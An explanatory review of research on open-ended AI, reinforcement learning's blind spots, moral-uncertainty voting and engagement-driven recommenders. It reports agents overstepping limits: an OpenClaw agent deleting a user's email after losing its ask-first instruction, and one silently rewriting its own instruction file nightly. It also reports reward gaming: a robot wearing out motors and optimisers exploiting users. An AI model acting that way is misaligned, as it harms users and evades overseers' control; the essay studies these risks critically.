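Sheth and colleagues infer that because unpredictability is part of the definition of open-endedness, passing a safety test today doesn't guarantee that a system's later output will be safe. The inference about testing is sound, but unpredictable output isn't necessarily harmful. A harmless program that composed endlessly surprising tunes would satisfy both conditions for open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a loss of alignment with human values doesn't follow from the definition alone. The learnability condition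 also helps an overseer who keeps watching, which supports the paper's advice to test such systems continuously and to limit how much each output may differ from the last so that people can keep up.

Their real-world examples come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that they regard as a forerunner of open-ended systems. In one reported case, an agent compressed its working memory, lost an instruction to ask before acting, and began deleting its user's email. That failure is serious but has little to do with novelty. In a more relevant report, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

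They also make the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, which grew to more than 300,000 users in 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-on skills. Software that spreads quickly often has security holes, so this is weak evidence for a law about open-endedness.

Lehman argued in 2019 that open-ended search can also make AI safer, because algorithms that collect diverse solutions could collect diverse failures too, and expose rare ones before deployment. His example was work by Anh Nguyen and others, who evolved many different patterns that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. Sheth and colleagues accept that this is useful, but reply that the same mechanisms can produce failures outside anything the testers evaluated. Both points can be true, and the risk depends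 largely on where the search runs. Developers can fix failures found in a test environment, but if an agent keeps changing after release, its failures may first appear while people are using it.

### The Knightian blindspot

Lehman went further in 2025 and argued that conventional training has a safety problem that open-ended processes might solve. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can express as a probability, from uncertainty, which they cannot. For example, nobody could have estimated the chance of inventing the wheel before someone had thought of a wheel. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning does not account for this kind of uncertainty.

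In its usual form, reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full weight. The standard set-up also assumes that the world after training is the same as the world during it, and that each trial starts afresh. A robot may then learn to gain a little speed by wearing out its motors, since the damage never carries over into the next trial.

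More training data doesn't remove the problem in principle. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and then finds a new species whose measurements fall among the edible ones. Its network will probably classify the new species as food, though the sensible response to an unknown mushroom is to leave it alone.

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train", in which designers collect every situation they can think of, train one system on them all, and release it. Evolution instead works by "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different ways of living, which are in effect bets on the future, and unforeseen events eliminate those that fail. Zebra mussels carried from Europe in ships' ballast tanks thrived in the Great Lakes, even though conditions there were unlike those they had evolved in.

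The mussels are a selected example, because we don't notice the species that died out after a similar journey. Evolution's record also consists largely of failures. The paper mentions the trilobites, which went extinct after more than 200 million years. Life as a whole is robust partly because it can survive the loss of almost any species, but a hospital or a car maker can't treat its customers as expendable, so failures would have to be filtered out before release. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different solutions to ordinary situations and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases, but a person or a language model still has to think of the cases. They acknowledge a similar limit when they discuss using language models to imagine new training environments. Their idea of training language models on text in the order people wrote it depends less on invented cases, because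 the text from each period tests what the models learned from the period before.

Language models look like a counterexample, since they were trained conventionally and handle a wide range of requests. Lehman and colleagues answer that the training text is so broad that most everyday requests resemble something in it. They point to ARC, a set of puzzles that require skills with little support in the training data, as a harder test. Language models had done badly on ARC until shortly before the paper appeared. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that such failures change as models improve, so the argument can't rest on any one of them.

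Others have tried to fix reinforcement learning from within. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) lets an agent discover states it did not know existed and gives each an uninformative starting value. It proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning, and this limit is competitive with those for agents that never face such surprises. This weakens any claim that the mathematics can't accommodate unknown unknowns at all, but the method doesn't help an agent whose first encounter is fatal, as in the mushroom example. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) proposes using novelty search to generate new objectives and optimisation to pursue them.

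### Two networks that draw the same skull

Lehman's other argument from 2025 is about what training leaves inside a network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, he, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) returned to the Picbreeder skull that the automated runs had failed to reproduce. They converted the skull's network into a standard layered form, reset its connections to random values, and trained it to copy the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting all the connections a little at a time to reduce the error. Unlike the earlier runs, the retrained network drew practically the same skull.

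A Picbreeder network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so researchers can draw each unit's output as a picture. In the original network, left-right symmetry appears early and later units build on it, while in the trained copy it appears only in the final layer. The team also varied one connection at a time. In the original, varying one connection opened the mouth and varying another made an eye wink, but in the copy every such change only distorted the image.

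Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too, and that they hamper generalisation, creativity and further learning. The order of discovery may explain why the copy differs from the original. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, so the skull's network inherited it, while the copy was trained on the finished picture from the start.

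The contrast is striking, but the evidence is a handful of small pictures, and the target isn't the only difference between the networks. People chose the skull's ancestors, and its network started small and grew as they chose. In Woolley and Stanley's earlier result, the same growing networks became bloated when they had a target, which suggests that the target matters but doesn't rule out the other causes. Training on a single skull also does little to make a network learn what skulls have in common, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many might fix the problem.

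For language models the evidence is more indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had a separate method for counting each group. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may remain even when the error has gone, as it does in the copied skull. That is possible, but it means that correct answers to familiar questions can't count against the hypothesis. They also make a more testable prediction, that models will be clumsy at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data to hide the fracture. Original work by models there would count against the hypothesis.

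## What should AI aim for when values are disputed and choices mislead?

Even if engineers could control an AI system perfectly, they would still have to decide what it should do, and people disagree about ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) looked for a way to build an agent without first deciding which ethical theory is right. They borrowed the idea of moral uncertainty from philosophers such as William MacAskill. A morally uncertain agent has a degree of belief in each of several theories, and all of them affect what it does.

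The two main examples are utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much wellbeing it produces, and deontology, which judges it by rules or duties. Many deontologists think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, while most utilitarians see no difference.

### Adding up the theories

The simplest way to combine theories is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives every action a score, and the agent adds up the scores, weighted by its belief in each theory:

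E(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

Here W₁(a) is the first theory's score for action a, and C₁ is the degree of belief in that theory. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based score counts only people the agent harms by acting.

| | Utilitarianism (belief 0.4) | Duty-based theory (belief 0.6) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with duty scores × 10 |
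|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6.4 |

Diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2, so the agent diverts. But nobody knows how many deaths one broken duty is worth, so the −1 in the duty column could just as well be −10. The duty-based theory would still rank the actions in the same order, but diverting would now score −6.4. The agent would then do nothing, and five people would be hit because of an arbitrary choice of units.

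### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on how much the agent believes it, not on the size of the numbers it uses. They call this "proportional say", and they tested two voting methods meant to achieve it.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and tries to get the best result under that theory. Each network has the same budget to spend on votes for or against each action. The agent weights the votes by its belief in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. This solves the problem of theories measuring value in different units, but it lets the networks vote tactically. In the trolley problem, both networks spent their whole budget on the action that was best under their own theory, so the theory the agent believed more always won, whether two or ten people were on the track. The number of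 people affected the result only when each run contained two trolley problems and the networks could gain by saving some of their budget.

Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and the duty-based theory favoured doing nothing, while diverting was tolerable under both. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting.

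Variance voting prevents tactics by calculating the votes directly from the scores:

V(a) = C₁(Q₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂(Q₂(a) − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

Q₁(a) is the first theory's score for an action and everything that follows from it, μ₁ is the average of its scores for the available actions, and σ₁ is how widely its scores typically spread across the situations the agent meets. Dividing by σ₁ cancels the units.

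Suppose the agent has the beliefs in the table and each run has one decision, with 1 to 10 people on the track. The utilitarian spread is about 2.6 and the duty spread is 0.5. With five people on the track, the utilitarian vote for diverting is 0.4 × 2/2.6, or about 0.31. The duty vote against it is 0.6 × 0.5/0.5, or 0.6, so the agent does nothing. With ten people, the utilitarian vote rises to about 0.69 and the agent diverts. Multiplying the duty scores by ten changes neither result, because the duty spread also grows tenfold. Variance voting also chose the compromise in the large-man problem when the two beliefs were fairly close.

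Its weakness appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harmed a huge number of people. Both theories ranked it last and the agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The doomsday action scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the duty-based theory. In the worked example, that would raise the utilitarian spread from 2.6 to about 140 and the duty spread from 0.5 to about 4.5. The difference between one death and five would then have little effect on the utilitarian vote. Nash voting did not have this problem.

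Some failure of this kind was to be expected, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter dictates the result. An agent that instead chose a theory at random at every step, in proportion to its belief in each, would eventually press the doomsday button, even if it had only a 0.1% belief in a theory that favoured doing so.

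Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that philosophers had mostly not considered, because an agent makes many small decisions in a row. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Standard training calculated the utilitarian scores as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. The utilitarian vote for the lie was therefore strong, but utilitarianism often lost the next vote, on pushing, so the lie achieved nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by calculating each theory's scores from what the combined agent would actually do next.

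The experiments are tiny. Training was sometimes unstable, and Ecoffet and Lehman then picked by eye the result that seemed closest to equilibrium. They also wrote the moral scores by hand and took the beliefs as given, suggesting that the beliefs might come from the designer or a survey. The voting methods are therefore a way to combine moral views fairly once somebody has put them into numbers, and putting them into numbers may be harder. Ecoffet and Lehman also allow that a common scale might exist but be hard to find, in which case the simple weighted sum would be enough.

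### When choices mislead

Most commercial AI avoids moral theory by giving people what they choose. A recommendation system learns what each user is likely to click on or keep watching, and supplies more of it. This is usually justified by revealed preferences, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) objects that this assumption makes addiction impossible by definition, since whatever an addict chooses counts as what the addict wants. The assumption also lets a company treat engagement, roughly the time people spend on its product, as proof that the product is good for them.

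Lehman accepts that choices are often a good guide, because human appetites evolved in surroundings where following them usually met a need. Choices become a worse guide when companies can design products to be more attractive than useful. A lonely person may find scrolling through social media soothing but be no less lonely afterwards.

As an alternative to revealed preferences, Lehman uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people first look for food and shelter, then safety, then love and belonging, then esteem, and finally the chance to fulfil their potential. He claims only that the hierarchy gives a richer picture of people than those preferences do, not that it is correct.

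Lehman built a simulation called Maslow's Gridworld, a grid of 64 squares. A simulated person wanders the grid looking for squares that meet its lowest unmet need. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that falls by 1 at every step, and an ordinary square raises the matching need by 7. The person remembers the squares it has visited and returns to the most attractive one, which may not be the one that best meets the need.

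Lehman then added squares that were very attractive sources of belonging but worked slowly. They fill belonging at a quarter of the normal rate, a gain of only 0.75 per step after decay. Filling belonging from empty would take more than 130 steps, while hunger goes from full to empty in 100. The person usually has to leave to eat before its need for belonging is met, then returns to the same square, and seldom reaches esteem or anything higher. In 40 runs, these worlds produced more engagement and less flourishing, which Lehman measured as the average number of needs met.

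In a second experiment, an evolutionary algorithm redesigned the grid, starting from a world where attractive squares also worked well. It could change the number of squares and how attractive and effective the added belonging squares were. When Lehman rewarded flourishing, engagement rose as well. When he rewarded engagement, both rose at first, because the person spent less time wandering. Then the algorithm produced squares that were attractive but barely worked, and flourishing fell while engagement kept rising. This is another example of Goodhart's law. The early phase is useful to know about because a company that compared engagement with its users' wellbeing at that stage would have seen both rising.

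The obvious objection is that the simulation assumes the psychology it illustrates. Lehman gave the simulated person a weakness for attractive squares, then showed that an optimiser would exploit it. He acknowledges that the results are intuitive, given the assumptions. The gridworld makes the argument precise, but testing whether real products affect people this way requires experiments on people.

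### Evidence from people who use chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to claim feelings. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

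After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants reported increasing sadness over the month when conversations ended, and the increase was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

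This supports part of Lehman's argument, because people's attachment to a product grew while their enjoyment of it faded. It doesn't show that flourishing fell, since a lack of benefit doesn't imply harm, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Most importantly for developers, Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's immediate reactions, which are commonly used to train models, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later.

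*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer but without random assignment. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots heavily for company had slightly lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link between heavy use and lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. People who were already becoming unhappy may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot, so we can't tell from this study which came first.

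### Care and respect

Lehman's alternative to engagement comes from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated love as a skill people can learn. Fromm divided it into four parts. Care is active concern for another person's life and growth, and responsibility is being able and ready to respond. Respect means wanting the other person to grow in their own way and for their own sake. Knowledge is a deepening understanding of who they are. None of these obviously requires a machine to have or fake feelings, and a recommendation system could in principle act on all four.

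Spencer Greenberg suggested on Clearer Thinking that this might simply redefine the word "love." Lehman replied that the word already has many meanings, and that Fromm's draws attention to a neglected one. Lehman gave the example of a video service that helps a lonely user leave the site and meet someone.

To test care, Lehman turned the simulated person's movements into a diary. Time on an ordinary belonging square became "met with friends", and time on one of the attractive but slow squares became "browsed social media". He had an OpenAI language model, davinci-003, summarise the diary, then asked the model whether, from a trusted friend's perspective, this person was growing towards their best life. It answered correctly in all 15 runs of the good world and all 15 of the bad one. An older model was right 86% of the time.

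The test was easy, because a typical diary from the bad world consisted of work, meals and 280-minute sessions of social media, and the model needed only the common opinion that this is unhealthy. Still, the model's judgement was a useful target. When Lehman had an optimiser redesign the grid to make the model answer "yes", the simulated person met 3.60 needs on average, more than in either the good or the bad world.

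That common opinion is unfair to people who flourish online, so Lehman tested respect using two kinds of simulated user. Both spent long hours on social media, but one was addicted to it and the other had found a supportive community there. The care test wrongly classified the second kind as stagnating. Lehman then let the system ask users how they felt about their activities, and it told the two kinds apart perfectly, again with 15 runs of each.

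The simulation matters more here because a language model also played the users. Lehman told the model that one user was "easily addicted to social media" and tended to feel inadequate, and that the other could easily find nourishing communities. When the system asked, each simulated user described the experience it had been assigned. A real addict might insist that everything is fine. Lehman himself argues against relying on revealed preferences because people often misunderstand what is good for them, and that misunderstanding affects what they say as well as what they choose. He acknowledges that studies with real people are the necessary next step.

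Lehman addresses part of this problem in his tests of knowledge, which look for patterns that people may not notice in themselves. A language model wrote diaries of imaginary couples, and the system inferred from them whether each partner was anxious, avoidant or secure in relationships. It was right 87% of the time overall and 97% once it had at least four entries. But when Lehman paired an anxious or avoidant partner with a secure one, it usually labelled both secure.

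The system in the respect test also answered "I'm sorry to hear that" when a simulated user reported feeling inadequate, although it couldn't feel sorry. The paper argues against such behaviour. Lehman acknowledges that the system did this and says he wants to make it controllable. His reasons are partly ethical, since he doesn't want machines to mislead people about what they are or to displace human relationships. On Clearer Thinking he said that AI companions might help people who are really struggling, but that the idea of an industry built on them "creeps me out". He imagined a companion that turned a little cold when its user declined to pay for the premium version.

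### Who decides what counts as support?

A system that acts on its own idea of someone's good can easily become paternalistic. Lehman first replies that machine love includes respect by definition, so a system that overrides people's aims does not meet the definition. He adds that a system should keep checking with users whether it is having the effect they want, and let them opt out or, ideally, substitute a version they prefer. He also wants several competing versions, suited to different cultures and tested on a small scale, with none becoming dominant.

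Lehman also suggests that a system could handle moral uncertainty by containing several independent versions of machine love. It would act where they agree and avoid anything that even one of them rates as deeply harmful. This is more cautious than the voting methods, but it doesn't weight the versions by how likely people think they are to be right. A single extreme version could therefore block almost anything, even if people had very little confidence in that version.

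The right to opt out protects people from a system that misjudges them, but it relies on the same choices that Lehman distrusts, and someone hooked on an engaging product can opt out of the supportive one. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest a partial answer. They distinguish imposing goals on people from giving guidance that people have authorised, where a user asks a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their longer-term aims. A person who asks in the morning for help with scrolling less at night has given consent, even if they resent the help by midnight. This seems right for people who know what they want to change, but it does less for those who have never thought of asking for help.

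### Measuring wellbeing without worshipping the measure

In 2024 Lehman and Amanda Ngo, a coach who had worked on AI products, published the essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* in The Gradient. After reading widely in philosophy, psychology and economics, they were still unsure which theory of wellbeing was right, but they decided that this needn't stop anyone from trying to improve it. Most accounts agree that supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and good emotional experiences make a life go better, and people have always managed to help each other without a final theory. Lehman and Ngo argue that society needs concrete pictures of a good future with AI, because preventing harms one at a time doesn't establish what a school or a dating app should become.

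They propose measuring AI's effects at four levels, with autonomy as their example. Researchers would test whether a model can recognise how skilled a user is, and whether it asks useful questions instead of just giving answers. They would also study whether people let the model take over tasks they find meaningful, and survey users about whether they feel more able to reach their goals.

Lehman and Ngo recognise the danger of optimising a flawed measure. If a measure of happiness left out autonomy, a system might raise it by making people's decisions for them. They therefore want many imperfect measures that people keep revising, which they call "metric federalism", and they don't want developers to optimise any of them directly. But they also hope that public benchmarks will make companies compete to support wellbeing. Companies that compete on a benchmark have an incentive to optimise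 for it, and the essay doesn't really resolve this conflict. Having many measures would make each one less worth gaming, but it would also let a company advertise whichever one it did best on.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes one such benchmark, which tests language models on seven dimensions, including close relationships, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. No model reached the target of 90 on all of them. The designers chose that target themselves, and many users would dispute whether a chatbot should be good at supporting faith. The test also scores the models rather than the lives of their users, so it covers only the early levels of Lehman and Ngo's scheme.

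Lehman had meanwhile tried to find a better measure for recommending books. In episode 38.6 of AXRP (January 2025), a podcast on AI risk, he described the project to the host, Daniel Filan. Star ratings show whether people enjoyed a book, but Lehman wanted to recommend books that readers would be grateful for years later. Some users of the book site Goodreads had reviewed their reading over many years, so he searched for reviews that said a book had changed the reader's life. When he ranked books by the share of such reviews, self-help books by authors such as Tony Robbins came out on top. Lehman thought some of these books might really change lives, while others might only produce excitement about a new idea. Filan added that a life-changing book may well be self-help, even though most self-help books don't change lives.

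Lehman suggested that a recommender could instead describe how a book might affect a reader and let them decide. It could also start from an ambition the reader already has, such as appreciating *Ulysses* one day. Neither idea settles whether a change is for the better, because the reader who judges it afterwards has been changed by it. Lehman said that he had wanted to be an astronaut as a child, and that his childhood self might find his present life boring.
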